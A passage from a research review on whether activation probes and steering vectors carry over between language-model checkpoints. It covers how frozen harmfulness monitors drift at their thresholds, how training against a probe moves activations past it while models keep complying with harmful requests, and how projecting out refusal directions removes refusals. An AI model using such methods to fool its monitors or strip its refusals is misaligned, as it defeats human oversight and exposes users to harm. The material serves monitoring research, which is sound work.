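How much this affected the results depends on the length of $p$ relative to $Av$. On 13 multiple-choice tasks, the larger model's scores under mapped vectors and under its own vectors had average correlations of 0.73 to 0.98. Both sets of scores came from the same model answering the same questions, so they would correlate even if neither vector had much effect. Steering with $p$ alone and with $Av$ alone would show how much each affected the results.

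### Maps across several layers

All the maps so far pair one source layer with one target layer, so they can't correct for a computation that has moved to a different depth. Bello and colleagues sketched a more general map in which every source layer contributes to each target layer, but found that training it took too much compute.

*Learning Cross-Model Activation Alignments with Explicit Many-to-Many Layer Maps* (Sudakov, Bar-Shalom and colleagues, 2026) introduces a less resource-intensive version called MATCHA. For each prompt and target layer, MATCHA computes a weighted average of the last token's activations across all layers of the source model. A projection and a small neural network, shared by all layers, then convert this average to the target model's coordinates. The team trained MATCHA on 42 ordered pairs from seven instruction-tuned models with 1 to 8 billion parameters.

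The weights mostly matched layers at similar relative depth, but each target layer drew on a band of neighbouring source layers. On 300 held-out prompts, the target model's real activation had the correct mapped activation as its nearest neighbour 96 to 97% of the time, compared with 86 to 92% for a version that paired layers by relative depth. Restricting MATCHA to one source layer per target layer made it worse on every retrieval measure. A plain neural network without the layer structure did worst of the variants, so flexibility alone doesn't explain the gain.

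Retrieval is a fairly easy test here because the prompts covered many subjects, and even a rough map is enough to distinguish a recipe from a legal question. The team also mapped activations from one model to another and applied the second model's own probe for wrong answers. The average AUCs were 0.66 to 0.69, at most about 0.04 above the best alternative. A map can therefore identify nearly every prompt but only modestly improve the detection of a particular concept.

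The results come from separately trained models, whose layers have less reason to correspond than those of a model and its fine-tuned version. For two checkpoints of one model, a learned layer map would be most useful for finding out whether a computation has changed depth. It is less suitable as a correction before measuring similarity, because it can hide a change in depth that the researcher would want to report. Its weights also depend on the prompt, so the map isn't linear and can't be applied directly to a difference-in-means vector. The researcher has to map the activations for each prompt first and then subtract the averages.

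## Reading one checkpoint with another's probe

A cosine compares two vectors without testing whether either of them still works. Cross-application is the more direct test: the researcher takes a vector from one checkpoint (the donor) and uses it to read or steer another (the recipient). To read the recipient, the researcher fits a linear probe on the donor's activations, freezes it, and scores the recipient's activations with it:

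$$s(h) = \sum_j w_j\,\frac{h_j - m_j}{\sigma_j} + b$$

Here $m_j$ and $\sigma_j$ are the mean and standard deviation of coordinate $j$ on the donor's training prompts, $w_j$ is the probe's weight for that coordinate, and $b$ is an offset. Only the activation $h$ comes from the recipient. If the score is at or above a threshold, the probe flags the prompt, for example as harmful.

### Ranking and the decision at a threshold

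A frozen probe can rank prompts correctly and still flag the wrong ones, like the shifted probe in the last section. In this invented example, the researcher chose a threshold of 5.5 on the donor checkpoint.

| Checkpoint | Harmless scores | Harmful scores | AUC | Harmless flagged | Harmful flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Donor | 0, 1, 2, 3, 5 | 4, 6, 7, 8, 9 | 0.96 | 0 of 5 | 4 of 5 |
| Recipient, scores up by 3 | 3, 4, 5, 6, 8 | 7, 9, 10, 11, 12 | 0.96 | 2 of 5 | 5 of 5 |
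| Recipient, scores down by 3 | -3, -2, -1, 0, 2 | 1, 3, 4, 5, 6 | 0.96 | 0 of 5 | 1 of 5 |
| Recipient, scores doubled | 0, 2, 4, 6, 10 | 8, 12, 14, 16, 18 | 0.96 | 2 of 5 | 5 of 5 |

The AUC is 0.96 in every row, but in two of the recipients the probe now flags two harmless prompts, and in the other it misses four of the five harmful ones. A researcher should report the AUC to show whether the old direction still separates the classes, and also the error rates at the threshold if the probe will still be used as a monitor.

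### Sixteen public updates

Shire and Kim (2026), in *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, measured both on 16 updates of public models with up to 9 billion parameters. For each update, they trained a probe for harmful prompts on the older checkpoint, set its threshold to flag 1% of harmless prompts there, and applied the probe and threshold unchanged to the newer checkpoint. They repeated the test on a second dataset for two of the updates, giving 18 results.

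The false-positive rate at least doubled in ten of the 18 cases and fell by more than half in one. The largest rise, from 1.01% to 15.12%, came in going from the base version of Mistral-7B v0.1 to its instruct version. The AUC in that case fell by only 0.0058, from 0.917 to 0.911, and no other AUC changed by more. In the same case, the probe went from catching 40% of harmful prompts to catching 79%, so someone who checked only detection would have thought the probe had improved. Detection rose in all ten cases where the false-positive rate at least doubled.

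The only large drop came between Mistral-7B-Instruct v0.1 and v0.2, where detection fell from 74% to 37% and the false-positive rate fell to about a twentieth of its old value. The AUC again hardly changed, going from 0.978 to 0.973.

A check based on AUC would have missed all of this. *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?* (Duan, 2026) counts a probe as stale if its AUC falls by 0.05 or more, or ends below 0.70. None of the 18 results meets either criterion.

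The results don't show which kinds of update degrade a probe's performance most. False positives doubled in eight of the nine results for updates that started from a base model and used raw text, but in only two of the nine in a second group, which consisted mostly of updates to chat models. For the second group, Shire and Kim also used chat templates and averaged activations over the user's message only. Because the template and the extraction site changed along with the kind of update, they rightly decline to attribute the difference to the kind of update.

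The two doublings in the second group are also the least clean comparisons, because the prompt format changed along with the checkpoint. The newer Llama model's template adds a system block, and OLMo-2 goes from raw text to a chat template. When the team read the last template token instead, neither rate doubled, and the Llama rate fell by at least half. That run also chose the layer again, so the token may not be the only cause, but the result for the same pair of checkpoints depended on how the team read them.

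### How a small shift crosses a threshold

Adding the same shift $t$ to every activation changes every score by $\sum_j w_j t_j / \sigma_j$, so only the part of the shift that lies along the probe's weights matters. Shire and Kim show that even a small part can matter. They fine-tuned the Mistral base model on Alpaca's ordinary instructions and, separately, on the safety dataset PKU-SafeRLHF. They used LoRA, which trains small added matrices and leaves the original weights unchanged. The table gives the results after 25 steps, with lengths in standardised coordinates.

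| Fine-tuning data | Length of the average shift | Cosine with the probe | Shift along the probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca | 28.9 | -0.001 | about -0.04 |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 51.2 | 0.041 | about 2.1 |

The last column is the product of the other two. Both shifts are nearly perpendicular to the probe, yet the false-positive rate missed its target by a typical factor of 1.6 after training on Alpaca and about 10 after training on the safety data, averaged over layers. Each row comes from a single training run, so the comparison between datasets is tentative.

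General similarity measures can't detect such a shift. Between Llama-3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, for example, the centred kernel alignment was at least 0.993 at every layer, but the false-positive rate roughly tripled.

A strict threshold adds to the problem because the same shift in scores multiplies the false positive rate by a larger factor. If harmless scores follow a normal distribution, a threshold that flags 1% of them lies 2.33 standard deviations above their mean. Raising every score by 1.3 standard deviations then increases the rate to about 15%, as in the worst case above. With a threshold that flags 5%, the same shift increases the rate to about 37%, a 7-fold increase instead of 15-fold. On real scores, the average increase for that Mistral update was 17-fold at the 1% threshold and 5-fold at the 5% threshold.

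A change in spread matters too, as in the last row of the invented example. Shire and Kim shifted and rescaled the old harmless scores to match the new mean and standard deviation, then counted how many crossed the threshold. Across 63 combinations of update and layer in the second group, this reproduced the change in the false-positive rate to within a factor of 1.5 in 90% of cases, compared with 73% when they only shifted the scores. Many of these cases were easy because the rate had barely changed. In the 22 where it had changed noticeably, the full method succeeded in 17 and shifting alone in nine. The method can explain a change only after the fact, because it uses scores from after the update.

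### Why the angle is a poor guide

In *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, Tsatsos tested whether a donor's probe still works when the recipient's direction has turned far from the donor's. He used the 450 safe and unsafe prompts of XSTest to train a probe on each of the base models behind four R1 distillations (Qwen2.5-Math-7B, Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-14B and Qwen2.5-32B). He then applied each probe unchanged to the distillation and to the developer's chat version of the same base model. Every model read the same raw text.

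The direction from safe to unsafe prompts turned by 30 to 35 degrees in the distillations and by 17 to 34 degrees in the chat models. The AUC changed by -0.011 to +0.027, with no clear relation to the angle. For the two smallest rotations, both about 17 degrees, it changed by +0.027 and +0.006, and for the five rotations above 30 degrees it changed by -0.011 to +0.010. The uncertainty in each AUC is larger than most of these changes. For one distillation, the data are consistent with a loss of 0.045, so Tsatsos claims similar accuracy, not equivalence.

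Some simple geometry explains why a rotation of 30 degrees costs so little. Suppose each class forms a round Gaussian cloud, and the line between their centres turns by an angle $\theta$ away from the probe. Projecting onto the probe shrinks the distance between the centres but not the spread, so the class separation $d'$ becomes

$$d'_{\text{frozen}} = d'_{\text{refitted}} \cos\theta$$

When the two directions are 30 degrees apart, their cosine is 0.87 and the frozen probe keeps 87% of the separation. Under these assumptions, if a refitted probe has an AUC of 0.93, the frozen one would have 0.90, which is only 0.03 lower and a smaller drop than the cosine may suggest.

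The probes in the distillations kept 88 to 98% of the separation, while the angles predicted 82 to 86%. A plausible reason is that activations don't vary equally in all directions and a trained probe doesn't point exactly along the difference in means. Part of the rotation can therefore happen in directions that don't affect the probe's output. The extra separation is within the error for most of the individual models, though, and Tsatsos presents the finding as exploratory.

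He also measured 38 control directions from labels unrelated to safety, such as whether a prompt begins with "How". Most of them rotated about as far as the safety direction under distillation, so the rotation was mostly not specific to safety.

The thresholds were less stable than the rankings here too. OR-Bench is a separate collection that includes harmless prompts that sound dangerous. At their default threshold, the same probes flagged 29 to 42% of these harmless prompts in the base models and 38 to 68% in the distillations. The AUC for telling these prompts from toxic ones changed by only -0.015 to +0.042.

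### Frozen and refitted probes

A frozen probe can do worse on the recipient even when the information is still there, as Laubrock found, so it helps to fit a second probe on the recipient for comparison. Write $A_0$ for the donor probe's score on the donor, $A_F$ for its score on the recipient, and $A_R$ for the refitted probe's score on the recipient. Then

$$A_0 - A_F = \underbrace{(A_0 - A_R)}_{\text{lost linear decodability}} + \underbrace{(A_R - A_F)}_{\text{lost compatibility}}$$

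Ravulapalli and Chadha (2026), in *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training*, applied both probes across 2,400 steps of RL on programming tasks, starting from a 7-billion-parameter Olmo-3 base model. Their prompts paired several names with tasks, added distracting text, and asked for the task paired with one name. They tested whether the probes could decode the right task from the model's activations. The table shows their result, in accuracy, next to three of Tsatsos's transfers, in AUC.

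| Recipient | $A_0$ | $A_F$ | $A_R$ | Lost decodability | Lost compatibility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo-3-7B after RL on code | 0.864 | 0.714 | 0.792 | 0.072 | 0.078 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 0.878 | 0.875 | 0.881 | -0.003 | 0.006 |
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 0.908 | 0.897 | 0.930 | -0.022 | 0.033 |
| Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct | 0.899 | 0.926 | 0.951 | -0.052 | 0.025 |

In the Olmo model, the frozen probe lost 0.150 and the refitted one 0.072, so about half of the frozen probe's loss was a loss of compatibility. A refitted probe is useful even when the frozen one does well, because it can reveal a loss of compatibility that the frozen probe's score hides. In the last row, the donor's probe did better on Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct than on its own base model, but a refitted probe did better still. The classes had become easier to separate, so the frozen probe's score improved despite the loss of compatibility.

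Neither term corresponds directly to a geometric change. Ravulapalli and Chadha warn that the gap between their probes doesn't separate rotation from loss of information. A shift or change of scale in the activations can also make a frozen probe incompatible, especially when the measure is accuracy. A probe that chooses among many tasks has separate weights for each, so a shift common to all prompts raises some tasks' scores more than others and can change which task the probe picks. A refitted probe can do worse even when all the information remains, if the model now stores it in a form that a linear probe can't read or if there are too few prompts to fit the new probe well.

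The Olmo result comes from a single training run, and its analysis code and data aren't public. The fall in decodability is also less certain than the fall in compatibility, because another probe test on the same run, with ten names per prompt, showed no trend. RL doesn't always have this effect. In a preliminary test, Tsatsos found that four other RL checkpoints had hardly changed from their base models, and the AUC of a frozen safety probe moved by at most 0.002.

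Duan found more frequent losses in AUC. He trained probes for four properties of prompts on Gemma-2-2B and Qwen2.5-7B chat models, then tested them unchanged at six layers after 12 kinds of update. After compression to lower numerical precision, the AUC fell by 0.05 or more in about 2% of cases. After LoRA fine-tuning, it fell that much in 43 to 54% of cases, depending on the variant. In 42 cases where he also refitted the probe, the new probe typically recovered 98% of the lost AUC, so almost all of the loss came from the old probe no longer fitting the updated model.

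Shire and Kim saw much smaller changes in AUC than Duan did and don't explain the difference. The extraction site may be part of the reason. Duan read the last token of a chat prompt at fixed layers from 4 to 24, while Shire and Kim averaged over many tokens at the layer that worked best on the donor. In Laubrock's study of authorship, probes near the answer position transferred worse than probes on the text, and Duan found larger losses for probes on the response than for probes on the prompt. In Shire and Kim's data, the AUC fell by up to 0.106 at other layers. The models, data and training also differed, so this is only a likely explanation.

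Duan's "refusal-compliance" probes were his most stable, with large losses in only 8% of cases, compared with 57% for probes that detect personal information. He concludes that retraining a behaviour doesn't necessarily make its monitor unreliable. But the refusal-compliance labels came from XSTest, which sorts prompts by whether they are safe, not by whether the model refused them. The result is therefore good evidence that the distinction between safe and unsafe prompts survived retraining, but weak evidence about the model's decision to refuse.

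### When training targets the probe

The gap between frozen and refitted probes can become very large when the probe's own score is part of the training objective. In *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026), researchers took two chat models that complied with harmful requests and trained each to produce activations that a harmfulness probe would classify as harmless. With a frozen probe, the training loss fell to zero because the activations moved across the probe's fixed boundary, but the models kept complying, with harmfulness scores above 0.40 on a scale from 0 to 1.

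Probes fitted from scratch could still recover harmfulness after this training, so the classes were still separable, even though the old probe now put both on the harmless side. The paper's main figures for refitted probes, AUCs of 0.85 to 0.90, come from a different version of the experiment, in which the researchers kept updating the probe and the models did become less harmful. Those figures don't measure separability in the frozen-probe version.

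Ordinary fine-tuning doesn't reward moving activations past a particular probe, so this result doesn't indicate how far they usually move. It does show that a frozen probe's output can change completely without a corresponding change in behaviour.

### Repairing the probe or the threshold

If an update has mostly shifted and rescaled the scores, the easiest repair is to reset the threshold. Shire and Kim scored 1,000 stored harmless prompts on the newer checkpoint and chose a new threshold that flagged 1% of them. In all nine results from the first group, this brought the false-positive rate on other harmless prompts to between 0.98 and 1.02 times its target. This method needs no new labels, but the stored prompts have to resemble those the probe will be used on. Resetting the threshold also doesn't restore the old detection rate. In the worst Mistral case, the probe detected 40% of harmful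 prompts before the update and 35% afterwards with the new threshold.

A researcher can instead use an alignment map to convert the recipient's activations into the donor's coordinates. Duan did this without labels and repaired all 111 stale cases among the 216 tested, counting a case as repaired if the map recovered at least half of the lost AUC or raised the AUC above 0.70. That criterion does not test the threshold. Shire and Kim tried two kinds of map on their 18 results and on nine fine-tuning runs of their own. The false-positive rate remained off target by more than a factor of 1.5 in all 27 cases with an unrestricted linear map and in 13 with a Procrustes rotation. The AUC met Duan's criteria in every case, but it had already met them before the repair.

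Recomputing $m_j$ and $\sigma_j$ on the recipient partially refits the probe, even though its weights stay the same, and the result depends on the mix of prompts used. Recomputing them with the same balance of harmful and harmless prompts as in training brought the false-positive rate to between 1.0 and 1.7 times its target in the first group. With 99% harmless prompts, the rate was 5 to 24 times its target. The average of mostly harmless prompts lies further towards the harmless side, so subtracting it makes every prompt look more harmful. A researcher who standardises each checkpoint separately, on prompt sets with different proportions of harmful prompts, could produce the same error without any change in the model.

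### A chat model's direction in its base model

A direction found in a later checkpoint can also be applied to an earlier one. Tsatsos credits Arditi and colleagues with showing that base models already contain structure related to refusal. In an appendix to their paper, they report that a chat model's refusal direction also separates harmful from harmless prompts in the base model. This suggests that safety training used a distinction the base model already had instead of creating one.

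But harmful and harmless prompts are easy to separate if they also differ in subject and wording. Arditi and colleagues took their harmless prompts from Alpaca, as did Tsatsos in one of his tests. All of his probes separated toxic requests from Alpaca prompts with AUCs of 0.944 to 0.998. Against harmless prompts that sound dangerous, the base models' probes had AUCs of only 0.669 to 0.840, and a text-only classifier had 0.640. The high AUCs against Alpaca prompts could therefore come largely from alarming topics. Matched prompts, or at least a text-only classifier for comparison, would show how much of the separation is due to more than wording.

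Even if the separation reflects harmfulness itself, it doesn't show that the base model uses the direction. A base model predicts text, and a request for a weapon and a request for a recipe lead to different continuations, so its activations have to differ whether or not it ever refuses. Later layers may not read the direction that the probe reads. In one of the tests by Ravulapalli and Chadha, a probe decoded the correct answer on 95% of the trials that Pythia-1.4B got wrong, while guessing among the six listed answers would succeed on 17%. To find out whether a base model uses the chat model's direction, the researcher has to change the activations along it and see whether the output changes.

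## Steering one checkpoint with another's vector

Researchers test whether a recipient still uses a donor's direction by adding the donor's vector to the recipient's activations, or projecting it out, and measuring the change in output. For refusal, they usually measure the share of prompts that the recipient refuses. That share is hard to interpret on its own because some checkpoints refuse more than others without steering, and some are easier to steer with any vector.

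### The transfer score

The native vector, extracted from the recipient itself, provides a yardstick. Write $S_R(v)$ for the refusal rate of recipient $R$ when steered with the vector $v$, and $S_R(0)$ for its rate without steering. The transfer score from donor $D$ is the effect of the donor's vector divided by the effect of the native one:

$$T_{D \to R} = \frac{S_R(v_D) - S_R(0)}{S_R(v_R) - S_R(0)}$$

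A score of 0 means the donor's vector had no effect, and 1 means it worked as well as the native vector. If a chat model refuses 10% of harmless prompts without steering, 90% with its own vector and 50% with the donor's, the score is 0.5. The formula also works for projection, where both differences are negative if the vectors reduce refusal.

With several checkpoints, the transfer scores form a table of donors by recipients, with 1s on the diagonal. Unlike a table of cosines, this table needn't be symmetric, because a chat model's vector can work in the base model even if the base model's vector fails in the chat model.

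A score can exceed 1, because a difference-in-means vector isn't necessarily the most effective vector for its own checkpoint. The score is unreliable when the native effect is small. If the native vector changes the refusal rate by only 3 percentage points, an error of 1 point in the donor's result changes the score by about 0.33. If the native vector has no effect, the score is undefined. Researchers should therefore report the raw rates too.

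### Strength and other controls

If a researcher adds each vector at its own length, a short vector can fail to steer the recipient even when it points in the right direction. In a hypothetical example, the recipient refuses a prompt when the activation along its native direction exceeds 3. For harmless prompts, this activation is normally distributed with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The native vector has length 6, so adding it makes the model refuse 99.9% of harmless prompts. The table shows the refusal rates for two donor vectors.

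| Donor vector | At its own length | At the native length | At four times the native length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same orientation as the native vector, length 1.6 | 8% | 99.9% | 100% |
| Cosine of 0.25 with the native vector, length 6 | 7% | 7% | 99.9% |

At their own lengths, both vectors look almost useless. Scaling them to the native vector's length shows that one of them is perfectly preserved. At a very high strength, both vectors work and the difference disappears again. A high strength also hid some of the differences between the refusal vectors in *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*. Testing several strengths, with lengths matched at each one, avoids both errors.

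The example assumes that only the part of a vector along the native direction matters. In a real model, a long vector also pushes activations in other directions and can turn the output into nonsense. This is a particular problem when replies are scored by stock phrases. Du and colleagues, for instance, count a reply as a refusal if it opens with a listed phrase such as "I cannot" or "I'm sorry", so gibberish would be scored as a non-refusal. Reading a sample of the replies, or testing the steered model on ordinary questions, would reveal the problem.

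Random vectors of the same length, like those that Gupta and colleagues used, show how much of the effect comes from disturbing the model. Vectors for unrelated concepts, such as formality, are a more demanding control because they lie in directions that the model uses. They matter most when the experiment projects a direction out of the activations. Projecting a random direction out of an activation with 4,096 coordinates removes on average only 1/4,096 of its squared length, so it would almost always appear harmless.

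Adding a vector tests whether it is sufficient to produce the behaviour, while projecting it out tests whether the behaviour depends on it. Projection is unaffected by the vector's length, so if projecting it out doesn't change the behaviour, the wrong steering strength can't be the reason.

### Three Llama checkpoints

Du and colleagues compared refusal vectors from Llama-3.1-8B, the Tulu SFT checkpoint built on it, and Meta's Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. They added each vector to the recipient model's activations, without rescaling it, on 100 harmless prompts and projected it out on 100 harmful ones. The table gives their refusal rates, with transfer scores computed from those rates in brackets.

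| Recipient | Source of the vector | Added, harmless prompts | Projected out, harmful prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base | None | 0.01 | 0.21 |
| Base | Base | 0.59 (1) | 0.17 (1) |
| SFT | None | 0.01 | 0.99 |
| SFT | Base | 0.85 (0.85) | 0.99 (0) |
| SFT | SFT | 1.00 (1) | 0.79 (1) |
| Instruct | None | 0.00 | 0.98 |
| Instruct | Base | 0.08 (0.08) | 0.95 (0.03) |
| Instruct | SFT | 0.98 (0.98) | 0.36 (0.64) |
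| Instruct | Instruct | 1.00 (1) | 0.01 (1) |

The base model's vector fails to steer refusal in the instruct model. Adding it caused refusals on 8 of 100 harmless prompts, while adding the instruct model's own vector caused them on all 100. Projecting out the base model's vector lowered refusals of harmful prompts by 3 points, which could be chance.

The results for the SFT checkpoint are harder to explain, because the base vector produced more refusals of harmless prompts there than in the base model. Du and colleagues call this case abnormal and suggest that the SFT checkpoint is more inclined to refuse, and that preference training later reduced this inclination in the instruct model. But the instruct model wasn't trained from this SFT checkpoint, so comparing the two can't show what a later stage removed. If the SFT checkpoint is so easily pushed into refusing, random or unrelated vectors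 might do it too. The tables don't include results for either, so it isn't clear how much of the 0.85 depends on the vector's direction.

The transfer score of 0 for projection in the SFT checkpoint is also weaker evidence than it looks. Projecting out the checkpoint's own vector lowered refusals only from 0.99 to 0.79, so there was little effect for the base vector to reproduce. Projecting the same SFT vector out of the instruct model lowered refusals from 0.98 to 0.36, so a poor vector doesn't explain the small drop. The SFT checkpoint's refusals seem to depend less on this direction, or on any single direction, than the instruct model's do.

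The most surprising result in the table is that the SFT vector successfully steers the instruct model. It transferred far better than the vector from the base model, from which both models were trained. The paper's conclusion about limited forward transferability applies to transfer from the base model and doesn't imply that every round of post-training produces an incompatible direction.

### Strength, site and template in the Llama result

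Du and colleagues added the vectors without rescaling them and don't report their lengths, so the base vector may have been too short to work in the instruct model. A base model that refuses only 21% of harmful prompts could well separate harmful from harmless prompts by a smaller distance than a chat model does. A strength sweep would show whether this explains the 0.08, but the vector's length can't explain why projecting it out also failed.

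The vectors also came from different tokens, because the team searched for the best site in each checkpoint separately. According to their appendix, they selected layer 11 in all three checkpoints, but the fourth-last token in the base model, the second-last in the SFT checkpoint and the last in the instruct model. The cosines appear to compare these same vectors, so they also compare directions taken from different tokens.

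That mismatch might explain the very low cosine between the Llama-3.1 base and instruct vectors as much as post-training does. The base model's template ended with a line break, the word "Assistant" and a colon, so the fourth-last token is at or next to the end of the instruction. The last token of the instruct model's template comes just before the reply. Zhao and colleagues found that vectors from roughly these two positions had a cosine of only about 0.1 within a single Llama-2 checkpoint. Extracting a vector at each position from the instruct model would show how much the choice of token matters.

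In two other pairs of models from the same paper, the searches chose the same layer and the last token for both checkpoints, so these pairs help to separate the explanations. The table shows the instruct model's refusal rates, again with transfer scores in brackets.

| Recipient | Test | No vector | Native vector | Base vector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen1.5-0.5B-Chat | Added, harmless prompts | 0.03 | 0.68 | 0.27 (0.37) |
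| Qwen1.5-0.5B-Chat | Projected out, harmful prompts | 0.85 | 0.04 | 0.13 (0.89) |
| Gemma-2-9B-it | Added, harmless prompts | 0.02 | 0.75 | 0.09 (0.10) |
| Gemma-2-9B-it | Projected out, harmful prompts | 0.98 | 0.00 | 0.87 (0.11) |

The Gemma result supports the paper's conclusion. The base vector failed in both tests even though its layer and token position matched, and its length can't have affected the projection. The templates still differed slightly, because the team reworded Gemma's chat template for the base model and ended it with a colon.

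For Qwen, the paper also concludes that the base vector doesn't transfer successfully, but its results don't support this, since projecting the vector out had 89% of the native vector's effect. The weaker result for addition could be due to the vector's length. The Qwen pair also had the most similar templates, because the base model can handle the chat format. That similarity may have helped the transfer, or the base model may have learned to refuse in the chat format from instruction data in its pretraining. Results from one small model aren't enough to distinguish between these explanations.

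### Truthfulness as a control concept

If post-training had rotated the whole residual stream, vectors for other concepts should have failed along with the refusal vector. Du and colleagues tested this, in effect, with a truthfulness vector, extracted from the difference between activations on true and false statements such as "The city of Paris is in France." They added or subtracted the vector to switch the model's answer between "TRUE" and "FALSE", and measured the change as a fraction of the maximum possible change.

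The base model's truthfulness vector worked about as well as the native vectors. Its transfer scores ranged from 0.96 to 1.07 across six sets of statements and both post-trained Llama models, and from 1.00 to 1.03 in Mistral-7B-Instruct. The team extracted the Llama vectors at layer 12 and applied them at layers 8 to 12, close to layer 11, which they used for refusal. A rotation large enough to disable the refusal vector would probably have disabled the truthfulness vector too, unless it happened to leave that direction intact.

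Another experiment in the paper supports the same conclusion using whole activations instead of a single direction. The team had a model judge a false statement, then replaced its activation at one token with one recorded from a true statement. Putting the base model's activations into a post-trained model almost always changed the answer as expected, which would not have happened if post-training had heavily rotated the coordinates. Transfer from post-trained models to the base model often failed, which the authors attribute to new representations that developed during post-training.

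So general basis drift is unlikely to explain why the refusal vector failed. It is less certain that post-training changed refusal specifically, because every checkpoint read the same plain text in the truthfulness experiment but used its own template in the refusal experiment. The templates may therefore be part of the reason the truthfulness direction was stable and the refusal direction was not. Extracting the truthfulness vectors under the same templates as the refusal vectors would test this.

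### Transfer from chat models to base models

The informal experiments on base models mentioned earlier seem to contradict these results. They covered Qwen1.5-0.5B, Gemma-2-9B and LLaMA 1 7B, which was trained on web text from before the release of ChatGPT. Adding a refusal vector from either the base or the chat model made the Qwen and Gemma base models refuse over 88% of harmful requests, and projecting one out largely eliminated their refusals. The experimenters concluded that chat training strengthens a refusal mechanism that these base models already have.

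Transfer was less successful in LLaMA 1. Adding the vectors still induced refusals, but the base model's own vector often induced a different kind, a claim not to understand the request. Projection didn't work in the base model. In Vicuna, its chat version, projection worked only with Vicuna's own vector.

Both teams studied Qwen1.5-0.5B and Gemma-2-9B, so the choice of model can't explain the whole disagreement. Their experiments differed in several other ways.

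| | Du and colleagues | Informal experiments |
|---|---|---|
| Main recipient | Post-trained model | Base model |
| Strength when adding | The vector's own length | An adjustable multiple |
| Prompts used to extract a vector | 128 harmful, 128 harmless | 32 pairs |
| Source of harmful test prompts | AdvBench | JailbreakBench |
| Recipient's refusals of harmful prompts before steering | 85 to 99% | 48% on average |

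The choice of recipient is probably the most important difference, because the two teams mostly tested different combinations of vector and recipient model. When the informal experiments tested a base vector in a chat model, Vicuna, it failed, much as base vectors did in Llama-3.1 and Gemma.

Both halves can be correct for the same pair of models. In an invented two-coordinate example, the base model's harmful prompts average $(2, 0)$, and it refuses when the first coordinate exceeds 1.9. The chat model's harmful prompts average $(2, 6)$, and it refuses when the second coordinate exceeds 3. Harmless prompts average $(0, 0)$ in both models, so the harmful-minus-harmless vectors are $(2, 0)$ and $(2, 6)$, with a cosine of about 0.32.

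Adding the chat vector to a harmless prompt's activation in the base model gives $(2, 6)$, which is enough for a refusal. Projecting it out of a harmful prompt's activation leaves $(1.8, -0.6)$, just below the threshold, so the base model stops refusing. The chat vector passes both tests in the base model, but the base vector fails both in the chat model because it never changes the second coordinate.

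The example relies on the base model's typical harmful prompt lying only just above the threshold, so that removing even a small part of the relevant component can stop a refusal. That fits a base model that refuses about half of harmful requests. The example also shows that successful transfer one way doesn't settle which description is right, because the base model contains a refusal mechanism that the chat vector can affect, and chat training has also replaced that mechanism with a different one.

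### Aligned directions with unequal effects

A high cosine between native vectors doesn't guarantee equal effects. In *Refusal geometry reflects refusal training*, Labunets (2026) examined five released checkpoints of OLMo-2-1B, an open model with a documented lineage. The checkpoints were the base model, the SFT model, the models after preference training and after RL on checkable answers, and the final instruct model. For each checkpoint, Labunets extracted a refusal vector using 60 AdvBench prompts and measured how much projecting it out reduced refusals.

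The base model seldom refused, and projecting out its vector had almost no effect. The other four models refused nearly all the prompts. From SFT onward, the vectors had high cosine similarity with the final model's vector across layers, and their lengths were broadly similar. Yet projecting out the vector had a much smaller effect in the SFT model than in the three later ones. The model's dependence on the direction therefore changed considerably after SFT, although the cosines alone would suggest that little about refusal had changed.

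Labunets steered each checkpoint with its own vector, so the results would fill only the diagonal of a donor-by-recipient table. Steering the SFT model with the final model's vector would help explain the difference between them. If the effect were also weak, the difference would lie in how the SFT model produces refusals. If it were strong, the SFT model's own vector would be the weaker one, despite its similar orientation. The first result seems more likely because the vectors are so similar, and it would match the Tulu SFT checkpoint, whose vector worked better in Meta's instruct model than in the checkpoint itself.

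The study used the same prompts to extract and test each vector, so the effects may be smaller on new prompts. Its checkpoints differ in data and training length as well as in method, so it presents the comparison as descriptive.

Further evidence comes from *Does Downstream Fine-Tuning Undo Embedded Activation Steering?*, which studied five instruction-tuned models with 3 to 14 billion parameters. The researchers built a steering intervention into each model's weights to make the model either refuse less or answer more briefly, then trained it further. The new behaviour faded when the later training data contradicted it but otherwise persisted. Even where the behaviour had largely reverted, further training had undone less than 2% of the change to the weights. The researchers infer that the models developed other pathways around the intervention. Comparing only the weights would have suggested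 that the intervention was still in place.

### Vectors trained for reasoning

The experiments so far used extracted vectors. In *Small Vectors, Big Effects*, Sinii, Balagansky and colleagues (2026) trained theirs instead. They added one vector to the output of every layer of a frozen model and trained the vectors with RL on mathematics problems. In Qwen2.5-Math-7B, this raised the average score on six mathematics benchmarks about as much as training the whole model did. The team then moved complete sets of vectors between models of the same family and size. The table gives the transfer scores, which compare the accuracy gain from the transferred vectors with the gain from the recipient's own vectors.

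| Recipient | From base | From instruct | From math |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 1 | 0.38 | 0.32 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct | 0.94 | 1 | 0.31 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 0.36 | 0.21 | 1 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1 | 0.36 | 0.74 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 0.55 | 1 | -0.34 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 0.32 | 0.05 | 1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1 | 0.28 | n/a |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 0.74 | 1 | n/a |

In all three families, base-model vectors worked better in the instruct model than instruct-model vectors did in the base model. Refusal vectors from Gemma showed the opposite pattern, so neither direction works better in general. One possible reason for the result in the three families is that an instruct model can already lay out a solution, so vectors trained on it don't need to supply that skill, which the base model lacks.

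The negative score is weak evidence that the math model's vectors harm Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, because its denominator is small. That model scored 35.8 without vectors and 38.9 with its own, so the denominator is only 3.1 points. With the math model's vectors it scored 34.8, and this 1-point loss produced a transfer score of -0.34. The 0.55 in the same row represents a gain of 1.7 points.

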